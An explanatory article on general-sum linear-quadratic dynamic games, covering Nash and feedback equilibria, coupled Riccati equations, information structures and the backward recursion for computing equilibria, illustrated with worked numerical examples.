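# General-sum linear-quadratic games: existence, computation and learning of equilibria

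## What is a general-sum linear-quadratic game?

A general-sum linear-quadratic (LQ) game models several players who act on a shared system over time, each trying to minimize its own cost. It is linear because the system's next state is a weighted sum of its current state and the players' actions. It is quadratic because the costs grow with the squares of the state and the actions. "General-sum" means that the costs need not add up to zero or any other constant, so one player's loss need not be another's gain. LQ games belong to dynamic game theory, which studies games where players' earlier decisions affect the situation they face later. They extend the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control engineering, to several players. Economists use them to model firms that compete over time, and engineers use them for robots, vehicles and electricity markets.

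### Two agents and one number

The smallest interesting example has two players and a single number x as its state. At each step t both players add something to the number:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t)

The constant a determines how x changes when neither player acts. If a = 1, x stays where it is, and if a > 1, it moves away from zero. At each step, player i incurs a cost of x(t)² + u_i(t)², and its total cost is the sum of these over all time. Both players therefore want x at zero. But each player's cost includes only its own control effort, while both benefit from x being closer to zero, so their interests conflict.

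To see how, take player 2 away for a moment. What remains is an LQR problem, and player 1 can solve it by reasoning backwards. Suppose that the lowest possible cost from tomorrow on is p times the square of tomorrow's state, for some number p. Today the player then chooses u to minimise

x² + u² + p (a x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −k x, with k = a p / (1 + p). The best action is a push against the state, in proportion to its size, and k is the feedback gain. With this u, the cost from today on comes to 1 + a² p / (1 + p) times x², which is again a number times the square of the state. In an endless problem today looks just like tomorrow, so the two numbers must agree:

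p = 1 + a² p / (1 + p)

This is the problem's Riccati equation in its simplest form. For a = 1 it reduces to p² = p + 1, whose positive root is 1.618, and the gain is 0.618. Starting from x = 1, a lone player removes about 62 percent of the state at each step and incurs a total cost of 1.618.

Player 2 now returns with a rule of the same kind, u_2 = −k_2 x. The number then moves as x(t+1) = (a − k_2) x(t) + u_1(t), so player 1 faces the one-player problem again with a − k_2 in place of a. Its solution is player 1's *best response* to k_2, the strategy that minimises player 1's cost while player 2's strategy stays fixed. Each player's best-response gain falls as the other player's gain rises. For example, player 1's best response is the lone player's gain of 0.618 if player 2 does nothing, but 0.198 if player 2 uses a gain of 0.618.

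A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, meaning that no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own strategy. Here both gains are 0.355 at equilibrium. The table gives this outcome and some others for a = 1, starting from x = 1.

| Situation | Gain of player 1 | Gain of player 2 | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 |
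|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 acts | 0.618 | 0 | 1.618 | 1.171 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.355 | 0.355 | 1.229 | 1.229 |
| Lowest total cost | 0.414 | 0.414 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| Player 1 eases off | 0.318 | 0.414 | 1.186 | 1.262 |
| Both ease off | 0.318 | 0.318 | 1.270 | 1.270 |

At the equilibrium, both players push less than would be best for them jointly. If they agreed on 0.414, each would lower its cost by a little under 2 percent. But a player who expects the other to keep to 0.414 does best by easing off to 0.318, which raises the other's cost, and if both do this they end up worse off than at the equilibrium. The differences are small in this example, but the pattern is the same as in the prisoners' dilemma, where each player does what is best for itself and both lose as a result.

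### The general model and its notation

With N players and a state x made up of several quantities, the constants become matrices:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B_1 u_1(t) + … + B_N u_N(t) + w(t)

The matrix A moves the state when nobody acts, B_i carries player i's control u_i into the state, and w is random noise with mean zero. At each step player i pays

x(t)ᵀ Q_i x(t) + u_i(t)ᵀ R_i u_i(t)

where Q_i weighs deviations of the state from zero and R_i sets the price of effort. Different players may have different Q_i, and so may care about different parts of the state. Authors usually take R_i to be positive definite, which means that every push costs something, and Q_i to be positive definite or at least never negative in its effect.

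In a finite-horizon game, play stops after T steps and each player incurs a final cost that depends on the last state. *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2023) studies this version and lets the matrices and gains change from step to step. Over an infinite horizon, the sum of costs can diverge. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) leaves out the noise and draws only the starting state at random, so the sum converges whenever the state decays to zero. New noise at every step keeps the state from settling at zero. For that case, *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses the long-run average cost per step.

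Economists more often discount, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ below 1. For games whose state is a single number, Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026) point out in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria* that a discounted cost can stay finite while the state grows, as long as each step multiplies the state by less than 1/√γ. With γ = 0.81 that limit is about 1.11, so the state could grow by 10% at every step in an equilibrium.

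In the continuous-time version, called a *differential game*, A x plus the sum of the B_i u_i gives the rate of change of x, and integrals replace the sums over time. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Plank and Zhang, 2026) adds noise to such a game. Each player controls its own state, and its objective penalizes its effort and, in one example, its squared distance from the other players, as in models of flocking and opinion formation.

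The notation from here on is that of discrete time. Player i follows the rule u_i = −K_i x, where the matrix K_i is its feedback gain. (Some authors write the rule with a plus sign, which flips the sign of every gain.) Once every player's rule is in place, the closed-loop matrix

A_cl = A − (B_1 K_1 + … + B_N K_N)

moves the state. The gains are *stabilising* if the state then dies out in the absence of noise, which happens when every eigenvalue of A_cl is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Without discounting, and with Q_i positive definite, an endless game has finite costs from every starting state only under stabilising gains. In that case player i's cost from state x onwards is xᵀ P_i x, where P_i is its cost-to-go matrix and satisfies

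P_i = Q_i + K_iᵀ R_i K_i + A_clᵀ P_i A_cl

The first two terms on the right are the cost of the current step, and the last is the cost from the next state onward. The equation holds for any stabilising gains, whether or not they form an equilibrium. In the two-agent example, player i's cost is (1 + k_i²) / (1 − a_cl²) times the square of the starting state, where a_cl = a − k_1 − k_2. The table's figures come from this formula. Noise adds an amount that does not depend on the current state, and it does not change the best gains.

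The step that turned the two-agent game into a one-player problem works in general. Hold the other players' gains fixed and write F_i for A minus the sum of their B_j K_j. Player i then faces an LQR problem with F_i in place of A, and its best response is

K_i = (R_i + B_iᵀ P_i B_i)⁻¹ B_iᵀ P_i F_i

where P_i solves the matrix Riccati equation

P_i = Q_i + F_iᵀ P_i F_i − F_iᵀ P_i B_i (R_i + B_iᵀ P_i B_i)⁻¹ B_iᵀ P_i F_i

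With a single player, F_i is simply A, and this is the ordinary Riccati equation of the LQR, which has one relevant solution under standard conditions. Salizzoni and colleagues recall that in the finite problem, P converges to that solution as one works backwards from the last step, so the penalty on the final state affects only the last stretch of play. With several players, each F_i contains the gains of all the others. The N equations must then hold simultaneously, as *coupled* Riccati equations, and they lack many of the properties of the single-player equation.

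A set of gains is a Nash equilibrium when, for every player i and every alternative gain L,

J_i(K_1, …, K_i, …, K_N) ≤ J_i(K_1, …, L, …, K_N)

where J_i is player i's total cost. The comparison covers only linear rules, but little hangs on that. Against opponents with linear rules a player has an LQR problem, and no nonlinear rule beats the linear optimum there. An equilibrium in linear rules therefore survives deviations of any kind. It need not be the only sort: Salizzoni and colleagues note that nonlinear equilibria may exist as well, and that nobody has a general method for computing them. The definition also supposes that players observe the state and react to it. If they had to commit to a whole plan at the start, the equilibrium would in general be a different one.

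### Between teams and zero-sum games

Two extreme cases are much simpler than the rest. In a team, all players have the same cost, so the game is a single minimisation problem over all their controls. In a two-player zero-sum game, the costs sum to zero, so whatever helps one player hurts the other. General-sum games cover everything in between, where the players' interests partly align and partly conflict.

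In the two-agent example, both players attach the same cost to x, but u_1² appears only in player 1's cost and u_2² only in player 2's, so the game is not a team problem. A game with private effort costs cannot be zero-sum either, as Starr and Ho (1969) observed in *Nonzero-sum differential games*. When the two players' costs are added, both effort terms are positive and nothing cancels them. For the sum to vanish, each player's cost would have to include the opponent's effort with a minus sign, so that a player's cost falls when its opponent exerts more effort.

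A pursuit game can also be general-sum. Starr and Ho took an existing zero-sum model of an interceptor and its target and changed it so that each side's cost counted only its own control effort. The two sides still had directly opposed preferences about how close the interceptor should get, but both had a reason to save energy. When effort was weighted equally for the two sides, both costs fell if the pursuer used 80 percent of its equilibrium gain and the evader 71 percent. But if the pursuer stayed at 80 percent, the evader could lower its own cost slightly further by going up to 120 percent, which would greatly increase the pursuer's cost. The players in this game exert too much effort at equilibrium, whereas those in the two-agent example exerted too little. Starr and Ho saw no reason why an equilibrium should ever coincide with an outcome that the players could not jointly improve on,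 and they expected to find the prisoners' dilemma in most general-sum LQ games.

In *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, a longer Harvard technical report with the same title as the article, Starr (1969) gives the example of tenants who each heat their own flat in a shared building. Each tenant's cost depends only on the fuel used and the discomfort in their own flat, and they all like the same temperature. They are in a game only because heat leaks through the shared walls. For two identical flats, when it is 40 degrees colder outside than the tenants would like indoors, Starr found that cooperation could cut each tenant's cost by 7 percent from the equilibrium level. When one tenant cared less about the cold, a compromise that weighted their costs equally no longer suited both, but one that gave more weight to that tenant's costs still saved each of them 6 percent.

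### Origins and uses

Rufus Isaacs began studying differential games in 1954, and the work that followed dealt mostly with pursuit and evasion, almost always in zero-sum form. In 1967, James Case extended some of Isaacs's results to many players with separate costs. Starr and Ho then explained that the main change without the zero-sum assumption is that it is no longer obvious what a "solution" should be. They compared the Nash equilibrium with two alternatives, guarding against the worst that the others could do and negotiating a joint plan, and they singled out the linear-quadratic game as the special case in which one can calculate all three by solving ordinary matrix differential equations. Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder's textbook *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* has since become the standard reference, and both Hambly and colleagues and Salizzoni and colleagues take their basic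 equilibrium results from it.

Starr and Ho expected the theory to find its applications in economics, and one of the best-known uses is indeed a market. In a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Morton Kamien, firms choose how much to produce while the price adjusts only slowly to the total. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, use a step-by-step version:

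p(t+1) = s p(t) + (1 − s)(α − β × total output) + noise

Here p is the price, α and β describe demand, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how sticky the price is. The price is the state and the firms' outputs are the controls. A firm's production costs rise with the square of its output, so its profit is quadratic too, and minimising its cost in the game means maximising its discounted profit. The players no longer want the state at zero, and their rules gain a constant term. The conflict is the reverse of the one in the two-agent example, because a firm keeps the revenue from what it sells, while the resulting fall in price hurts every firm.

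Salizzoni and colleagues list robotics, autonomous driving and electricity markets among the engineering applications. The motion of cars and robots is not linear, so solving an LQ game is often one step in a larger calculation. Solvers for nonlinear games replace the problem near a current guess with a quadratic approximation, solve that, and repeat. *iLQGames* works this way, as does *ALGAMES* (2021), a solver for games with constraints such as collision avoidance. If an LQ game has a single equilibrium, ALGAMES finds it in one step of Newton's method.

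### Why researchers in machine learning took it up

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Many of the methods are *policy gradient* methods, in which each learner repeatedly adjusts its own rule in the direction that lowers its own cost. By 2019 such methods had contributed to strong play at the video game StarCraft II, among other results, but there was little theory about when they would work. Mazumdar and colleagues wanted a setting simple enough to analyse but rich enough to be informative. Other researchers had been using the one-player LQR to study reinforcement learning, and in 2018 Maryam Fazel and colleagues had proved that policy gradient finds the best rule for the LQR from any stabilising starting rule. The LQ game was a natural next step because it extends the LQR to several players.

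The linear-quadratic game suits this purpose because states and actions are continuous, as they are for a robot, while each player's whole strategy is a single matrix. An experimenter can also compute an equilibrium from the coupled Riccati equations and check whether the learners reach it, which is seldom possible in a game like StarCraft. If a learning method fails here, that is strong evidence against any general guarantee for it. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work in practice, where learners use neural networks on systems that are far from linear.

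A player's cost is infinite wherever the gains fail to stabilise the system, and the set of stabilising gains is not convex, so the average of two stabilising gains may not be stabilising. Hambly and colleagues point out that general convergence theorems for learning in games usually assume smooth costs, an assumption that LQ games do not satisfy.

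## How does what the players observe change the equilibrium?

If the players see less than the current state, or remember more, the same system and costs can lead to a different equilibrium.

### Plans, rules and memory

An *open-loop* plan is a list of controls u_i(0), u_i(1), … that player i fixes at the start, observing only the initial state. A *feedback* rule gives the control as a function of the current state and the time. A *strategy with memory* can also use earlier states. *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory* (Başar, 2026) uses "closed-loop" for strategies with memory, while many other authors use it for feedback rules.

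For a single player without noise, a plan fixed in advance and a rule that responds to the current state give the same outcome. Suppose one player controls x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) from x(0) = 1 for two steps and minimizes x(1)² + x(2)² plus the sum of its squared controls. The best plan is to apply −0.6 and then −0.2, which takes the state to 0.4 and then 0.2. The best rule is to remove 60 percent of the state at the first step and half of what is left at the second, which produces the same controls. The two agree because the player can predict every state, so observing it adds no information. With noise, the rule does better because a plan cannot respond to shocks.

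With two players, observing the state can change the equilibrium even when the state is perfectly predictable. Player 1 can influence player 2's later controls by changing the state if player 2 follows a rule that depends on the state, but not if player 2 has committed to a fixed plan.

### A two-step example

Let both players push on one number for two steps:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t), with x(0) = 1

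Player i pays x(1)² + x(2)² + u_i(0)² + u_i(1)².

The benchmark is joint control, where the players share the effort equally, so at the second step they choose u to minimise a per-player cost of (x(1) + 2u)² + u². This gives u = −(2/5) x(1) and a cost of x(1)²/5 each. At the first step they minimise (6/5)(1 + 2u)² + u², which gives u = −12/29 and a cost of 6/29 each.

In the open-loop game, player i takes the other's two controls as given and sets the derivatives of its own cost to zero:

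u_i(1) = −x(2)

u_i(0) = −(x(1) + x(2))

By symmetry, x(2) = x(1) − 2x(2), so x(2) = x(1)/3. The first control is then −(4/3) x(1), so x(1) = 1 − (8/3) x(1), which gives x(1) = 3/11. Each player's plan is −4/11 followed by −1/11, and each has a cost of 27/121.

We find the feedback equilibrium by working backwards from the last step. There, whatever x(1) is, both players choose −x(1)/3, and each incurs a further cost of (2/9) x(1)². At the first step player i therefore minimises (11/9) x(1)² + u_i(0)², so u_i(0) = −(11/9) x(1). This gives x(1) = 9/31, a first control of −11/31 and a total cost of 220/961 for each player.

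| | First control | x(1) | Second control | x(2) | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint control | −0.414 | 0.172 | −0.069 | 0.034 | 0.207 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | −0.364 | 0.273 | −0.091 | 0.091 | 0.223 |
| Feedback equilibrium | −0.355 | 0.290 | −0.097 | 0.097 | 0.229 |

The two equilibria use the same second-step response, a third of x(1) from each player. They differ in what player 1 expects to happen if it leaves x(1) too high by a small amount d. If player 2 has committed to a plan, all of d carries over into x(2) unless player 1 removes it. Under the feedback rule, player 2 removes a third of d, leaving two thirds for player 1. Each player therefore does less at the first step under feedback, because it expects the other to correct part of the remaining error.

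For the same reason, the open-loop outcome is no longer an equilibrium if the players can react. Suppose that player 2 pushes −4/11 at first and then follows the rule −x(1)/3. Player 1 then does best by reducing its first push from 0.364 to 0.350, which lowers its cost from 0.2231 to 0.2227. The saving is tiny, but player 2 has the same incentive, and when both act on it they end up at the feedback equilibrium, where costs are higher.

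Commitment helps both players in this example because their problem is too little effort, but open-loop play does not always have this advantage. Which version is right depends on whether the players can actually commit.

### Equilibria held up by threats

Now let the players remember x(0) when they choose their second control. From x(0) they can work out the value x̂ that x(1) should have if everyone keeps to the equilibrium. They can then treat any other value as a sign that somebody deviated. Consider the strategies

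u_i(1) = −x̂/3 − s (x(1) − x̂)

where the number s sets how strongly each player reacts to a surprise. If nobody deviates, the last term is zero. But it changes the incentive at the first step, where player i's condition becomes u_i(0) = −(x(1) + (1 − s) x(2)). Solving as before gives x̂ = 3/(11 − 2s) and a first control of −(4 − s)/(11 − 2s). Each player still faces a convex quadratic problem, so these conditions are sufficient, and every s other than 5.5 gives a Nash equilibrium.

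| Reaction s | First control | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|
| −10/3 | −0.415 | 0.208 |
| 0 | −0.364 | 0.223 |
| 1/3 | −0.355 | 0.229 |
| 1 | −0.333 | 0.247 |
| 3 | −0.200 | 0.480 |

With s = 0, the players ignore surprises in x(1), and the outcome is the open-loop one. With s = 1/3, the strategy reduces to the feedback rule −x(1)/3. With s = −10/3, the players come within half a percent of the cost of joint control because both threaten to push the state further from zero if x(1) is higher than agreed.

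The threat is not credible. If x(1) were 0.3 instead of the expected 0.170, each player would push by +0.377 under the strategy, although the best reply to the other's +0.377 is −0.339. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if its strategies remain an equilibrium from every state and time, including those the players never reach when they all follow them. Only s = 1/3 gives a subgame perfect equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium need not be subgame perfect, so it can rest on threats that no player would want to carry out.

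Başar discovered this multiplicity in the 1970s. Three publications of 1971, by Friedman, by Foley and Schmitendorf, and by Lukes, had claimed that LQ games have only linear Nash equilibria. His *A Counterexample in Linear-Quadratic Games* (1974) refuted the claim with a game even smaller than the one above. Both players push on x at the first step, and only player 1 acts at the second. Player 1 pays x(2)² and its own squared controls, and player 2 pays x(2)² and its one squared control. Player 1's second control is

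u_1(1) = −x(1)/2 + p (x(1)² − x̂²)

with x̂ again the expected value of x(1). For p = 0 this is the subgame-perfect rule, and from x(0) = 1 the costs are 0.245 for player 1 and 0.102 for player 2. For p = 1 the strategy is nonlinear, and the costs are 0.154 and 0.153. Player 2 now works harder at the first step, because player 1 would respond to a high x(1) by raising it further. As Başar notes, player 1's cost falls to zero as p grows without limit, at player 2's expense.

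Başar called the result "a serious threat to the validity of the existing results" in game theory. It affects some LQ games more than others. *Properties of Nash Solutions of a Two-Stage Nonzero-Sum Game* (1976) derives all affine equilibria of a two-stage game (those in which each strategy is linear plus a possible constant) and proves that the equilibrium costs are unique only if the game is equivalent to a team problem or a zero-sum game. The two-step example suggests why. Player 1 cares how player 2 will react because player 2's second control is not the one that player 1 would choose for it. In a team, player 2's control minimises the cost they share, and in a zero-sum game it maximises player 1's cost. In both cases, a small change in that control has no first-order effect on player 1's cost.

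A player who can announce a strategy before the other chooses may benefit from the extra equilibria. Başar and Selbuz showed in 1979 that this player, the leader, can reach its lowest achievable cost with a strategy that uses only the current and previous states.

### How noise removes the extra equilibria

Adding a random shock to x(1) in the two-step example makes x(1) differ from x̂ even when nobody has deviated, so the players have to carry out the reactions they announced. A reaction that is bad for the player who makes it then raises that player's expected cost, so only s = 1/3 remains.

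Başar proved the general result in *On the uniqueness of the Nash solution in linear-quadratic differential games*, submitted in 1974 and published in 1976. If the shocks are independent over time, have mean zero and can move the state anywhere, every equilibrium of a finite game uses only the current state, even if the players remember all earlier states. As the shocks shrink to zero, one equilibrium of the noiseless game remains. Reinhard Selten's well-known paper on perfect equilibria, submitted one month after Başar's, uses small random mistakes for a similar purpose.

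Noise also selects a single equilibrium when some players see the state and others have only open-loop plans. Başar showed in 1975 that the open-loop players then use plans linear in x(0), while the others use strategies linear in both x(t) and x(0). In 1977 he extended the analysis to continuous time, where the noiseless game again has uncountably many equilibria. With mixed information, the selected equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because a player who cannot see the state cannot adapt to it.

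These results do not rule out every nonlinear equilibrium. Infinite-horizon games have no last step from which to reason backwards, and economists have studied nonlinear feedback solutions, for example in a 2018 trade model with sticky prices by Luca Lambertini and Arsen Palestini. *On the Stability of the Best Reply Maps for Noncooperative Differential Games* (2017) gives a simple LQ game whose linear equilibrium rules are unstable under nonlinear perturbations.

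### When do open-loop equilibria exist?

Economists often use open-loop equilibria as a benchmark, for instance in models of environmental policy or of coordination between governments. In a finite-horizon game, one finds these equilibria by solving a system of linear equations. The two-step example has four equations, one for each player's control at each step, and they have exactly one solution.

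An endless game needs more care, and most of the theory is in continuous time. Let the state move as dx/dt = A x + B_1 u_1 + B_2 u_2, and let player i pay the integral of xᵀ Q_i x + u_iᵀ R_i u_i. Each player's optimality conditions are

u_i = −R_i⁻¹ B_iᵀ ψ_i

dψ_i/dt = −Q_i x − Aᵀ ψ_i

The vector ψ_i measures how much a small change in the current state would change player i's cost if the other player's plan stayed the same. If x has n components, then x, ψ_1 and ψ_2 together have 3n components, and one 3n × 3n matrix M determines how they evolve. An equilibrium is a solution of this system that starts at the given x(0) and decays to zero, provided that each player could solve its own one-player problem.

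The number of equilibria depends on how many directions of M decay. The starting state fixes n numbers, and the players' plans determine the other 2n through ψ_1(0) and ψ_2(0). If exactly n directions decay and each x(0) matches one combination of them, the equilibrium is unique. If more than n decay, there is typically more than one equilibrium. Because the conditions are linear, any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so an infinite-horizon game with more than one open-loop equilibrium from some starting state has infinitely many. Engwerda, in *Uniqueness conditions for the infinite-planning horizon Open-Loop Linear Quadratic Differential Game* (2005), credits this observation to Dirk Kremer, who made it for systems that are stable without control. Engwerda extends it to systems that each player could stabilise alone.

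A single growing number is enough to produce the problem. Let dx/dt = x + u_1 + u_2 with x(0) = 1, and let each player pay the integral of x² + u_i². For any constant c, the plans

u_1(t) = −1.366 e^(−1.732t) − c e^(−t)

u_2(t) = −1.366 e^(−1.732t) + c e^(−t)

form an open-loop equilibrium. The terms with c cancel in the state, which decays in the same way for every c, but they shift effort from one player to the other. With c = 0 each pays 0.827. With c = 0.5 player 1 pays 1.452 and player 2 pays 0.452. Player 1 cannot refuse the extra work: player 2's plan is fixed, and without that work the state would grow without bound.

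Engwerda gives exact conditions for a unique equilibrium from every starting state. Each player's own Riccati equation must have a stabilising solution, and so must the coupled open-loop equations

0 = Q_i + Aᵀ P_i + P_i A − P_i (S_1 P_1 + S_2 P_2), where S_i = B_i R_i⁻¹ B_iᵀ

In addition, the remaining 2n directions of M must not decay. Strong enough discounting generally ensures this, and in the example above a discount rate greater than 2 is enough. The equations for a feedback equilibrium have one more term, −P_j S_j P_i, which represents the reaction of the other player, j, to the state. Without this term, the matrices P_i need not be symmetric.

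Kremer and Ştefan, in *Non-symmetric Riccati theory and linear quadratic Nash games*, derive a related condition by instead stacking the two players' optimality conditions into one linear operator on whole plans, the counterpart of the four equations in the two-step example. For systems that are stable without control, they show that this operator has a bounded inverse exactly when the coupled open-loop equation has a suitable stabilising solution. Their result does not require the costs to be convex in the state, an assumption made in earlier work.

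### Does the difference disappear with many players?

Open-loop and feedback equilibria differ because a player can influence what the others do later. The difference should shrink in a large group where no player has much influence. Sanjari, Basar and Yuksel (2023), in *Isomorphism Properties of Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions Under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations*, cite a game with one equilibrium of each kind. The two are distinct for any finite number of players but converge to the same limit as the number grows.

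Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games*, bound the gap for a finite number of players N. In their finite-horizon games, each player has its own state and noise, and its control moves only that state. The players affect each other only through their costs. An open-loop strategy in these games may respond to the shocks but not to another player's deviation.

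The proof starts from a reference game in which no player's cost contains products of different players' states. A player may still dislike another's position, but it can do nothing about it, so the game splits into N one-player problems. Plans and rules then give identical outcomes, as they do for a single player. Cohen and Jian next change the cost matrices by at most ε_N, measured in the spectral norm, and track how far each equilibrium moves. For large enough N and weak enough interaction, both equilibria exist and

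gap ≤ K N³ ε_N²

Each player has an expected value for the largest squared difference in state and control over time, and the gap is the greatest of these values across players. The constant K can depend on the length of the game but not on N. If ε_N shrinks like 1/N², the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. If N^(3/2) ε_N stays bounded, the gap also stays bounded but need not vanish.

This condition is demanding. Suppose each player is penalized for its squared distance from the group's average position, as in simple models of flocking. The products of different players' states then contribute about 1/√N to ε_N, so the bound grows like N² and is useless. The two equilibria may still converge in such a game, but this theorem does not prove it. The theorem also does not cover games like the two-step example, where all players' actions affect the same state.

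### When the players see different things

So far, all players who observed anything observed the same state. If each player instead gets its own noisy measurement, the theory is still simple for a game with a single move. In *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games*, Basar and Ho (1974) let two players see separate noisy signals of a random number x and choose u and v. Each player's cost increases with (x + u + v)² and with its own effort. The equilibrium is unique and affine in the signals. A more accurate signal for either player lowers both players' expected costs, and if the players are otherwise identical, a small improvement helps the other player more than the one who receives it. In a duopoly, by contrast, a firm with better information about demand earns more and its competitor earns less.

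In games with several steps, the equilibria depend on what information the players share. *Two-Criteria LQG Decision Problems with One-Step Delay Observation Sharing Pattern* (Basar, 1978) studies two players who learn each other's measurements one step late, and proves that under certain conditions there is a unique equilibrium, with linear strategies. *Decentralized Multicriteria Optimization of Linear Stochastic Systems* (1978) extends this to any number of players. But if the players also see each other's past actions, there are again many equilibria, despite the noise. A player who knows another's measurement can calculate what the other should have done, compare it with the actual action and threaten to punish any difference. In a two-stage example in the paper, player 2's first control is −0.130 times its measurement when player 1 cannot see that control. When player 1 can see it,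 −0.210 times the measurement is also an equilibrium choice, along with infinitely many others.

If the players never share their measurements, each has to estimate what the others know, including what they have inferred about everyone else. Başar describes this as an infinite recursion that can require infinite-dimensional strategies, even in an LQ game with a unique equilibrium. Difficulties can arise even when the players share a goal. Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample is a team problem with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, but the best strategies are nonlinear because the two team members have different information.

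## How is the equilibrium of a finite game calculated?

To find a feedback equilibrium of a finite game, one works backwards from the last step, as in the two-step example. At each step, one solves a system of linear equations for all the players' gains. This system almost always has exactly one solution, but it can have none, in which case the game has no feedback equilibrium.

### The backward recursion

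Let the game last T steps, and let player i pay x(T)ᵀ P_i(T) x(T) for the final state in addition to its cost at each step. Suppose that the equilibrium rules for the later steps leave player i with a cost of x(t+1)ᵀ P_i(t+1) x(t+1) from step t+1 onwards. At step t, player i then chooses u_i to minimise

u_iᵀ R_i u_i + x(t+1)ᵀ P_i(t+1) x(t+1), where x(t+1) = A x(t) + B_1 u_1 + … + B_N u_N

The cost of the current state, x(t)ᵀ Q_i x(t), plays no part because nobody can change it any more. Setting the derivative to zero gives

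R_i u_i + B_iᵀ P_i(t+1) x(t+1) = 0

If R_i is positive definite and P_i(t+1) is positive semidefinite, the cost is strictly convex in u_i, and this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Now put u_j = −K_j x(t) for every player. The condition must hold for every x(t), so

(R_i + B_iᵀ P_i B_i) K_i + (sum over j ≠ i of B_iᵀ P_i B_j K_j) = B_iᵀ P_i A

where P_i stands for P_i(t+1). The later steps have already settled P_i(t+1), so the equation is linear in the gains. With two players, stacking the two conditions gives Φ K = g, where K is K_1 on top of K_2 and

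Φ = [[R_1 + B_1ᵀ P_1 B_1, B_1ᵀ P_1 B_2], [B_2ᵀ P_2 B_1, R_2 + B_2ᵀ P_2 B_2]]

g = [[B_1ᵀ P_1 A], [B_2ᵀ P_2 A]]

Each inner bracket is one row of blocks. With N players, the block matrix Φ has N rows and N columns of blocks built in the same way. The whole calculation is then:

1. Start at t = T − 1 with the final weights P_i(T).
2. Build Φ and g from the matrices P_i(t+1). If Φ is singular, stop and report failure.
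3. Solve Φ K = g for the gains K_i(t).
4. Compute A_cl(t) = A − (B_1 K_1(t) + … + B_N K_N(t)) and update every player's cost matrix: P_i(t) = Q_i + K_i(t)ᵀ R_i K_i(t) + A_cl(t)ᵀ P_i(t+1) A_cl(t).
5. Go back one step and repeat until t = 0.

Player i's equilibrium cost is x(0)ᵀ P_i(0) x(0). Φ has one row for each control of each player, so computing the equilibrium requires solving T linear systems of that size.

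In *Nash and Stackelberg Solutions to General Linear-Quadratic Two Player Difference Games*, Hämäläinen (1978) derived this recursion for two players whose costs may also contain products of states and controls. He solved player 2's condition for that player's gain and substituted the result into player 1's condition, which leaves smaller matrices to invert. The solution requires G_1, G_2 and G_1 − E_1 G_2⁻¹ E_2 to be invertible, where G_1 and G_2 are the diagonal blocks of Φ, E_1 is its upper-right block and E_2 is its lower-left block.

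Hämäläinen also found that a different update produces the open-loop equilibrium:

P_i(t) = Q_i + Aᵀ P_i(t+1) A_cl(t)

In the two-step example this reproduces the open-loop plans. The factor Aᵀ replaces A_clᵀ because players with fixed plans do not react to the state. In this version P_i no longer measures player i's cost.

### When does the recursion succeed?

The basic theorem appears in Başar and Olsder's textbook as Corollary 6.1 and Remark 6.5. As Salizzoni and colleagues state it, a finite game has a unique feedback equilibrium if and only if the stacked equation has a unique solution at every step, meaning that Φ is always invertible. The proof follows the recursion backward from the last step, where the players' conditions determine their controls for every state. The resulting costs are quadratic, so the same argument applies one step earlier. The proof also covers nonlinear rules,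 because for any given state the conditions are linear equations in the controls.

A smaller matrix gives an equivalent test. Each player's condition says that u_i = −R_i⁻¹ B_iᵀ P_i x(t+1). Substituting this into the equation for the next state gives

(I + S_1 P_1 + … + S_N P_N) x(t+1) = A x(t), where S_i = B_i R_i⁻¹ B_iᵀ

The determinant of Φ equals the determinant of the matrix in brackets times the determinants of all the R_i, so the two matrices are singular in the same cases. When the state is a single number and each player has one control, the equation becomes

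(1 + b_1² p_1/r_1 + … + b_N² p_N/r_N) x(t+1) = a x(t)

When the state is scalar, no term in the bracket is negative, so the bracket is at least 1 and the recursion never fails, however many players there are and however many controls each has. The recursion also never fails for a single player, or a team with one shared cost, with any number of state components. In that case the sum reduces to S P, a product of two positive semidefinite matrices, which has no negative eigenvalues. But a sum of such products with different P_i can have the eigenvalue −1, which makes the matrix in brackets singular.

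### A game without an equilibrium

Two players play for one step on a state with two components. Player 1 pushes only on the first component and player 2 only on the second:

x_1(1) = x_1(0) + u_1

x_2(1) = x_2(0) + u_2

In matrix terms, A = I, B_1 = (1, 0) and B_2 = (0, 1). Effort has the price R_1 = R_2 = 1, and the final weights are

P_1 = [[1, 2], [2, 5]] and P_2 = [[5, 2], [2, 1]]

Both matrices have positive diagonal entries and determinant 1, so they are positive definite. Written out, player 1 pays (x_1 + 2x_2)² + x_2² for the final state, and player 2 pays (2x_1 + x_2)² + x_1². Player 1 would therefore like x_1 to be −2 times x_2, while player 2 would like x_2 to be −2 times x_1. The block matrix is Φ = [[2, 2], [2, 2]], which is singular, and the two players' conditions are

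2u_1 + 2u_2 = −x_1(0) − 2x_2(0)

2u_1 + 2u_2 = −2x_1(0) − x_2(0)

The left-hand sides are identical, so both conditions can hold only if x_1(0) = x_2(0). There are then infinitely many equilibria, because the conditions fix only the sum of the two pushes. Otherwise there is no equilibrium, even if the players randomise, because a player's best response to a random push is a single push that depends only on the random push's average.

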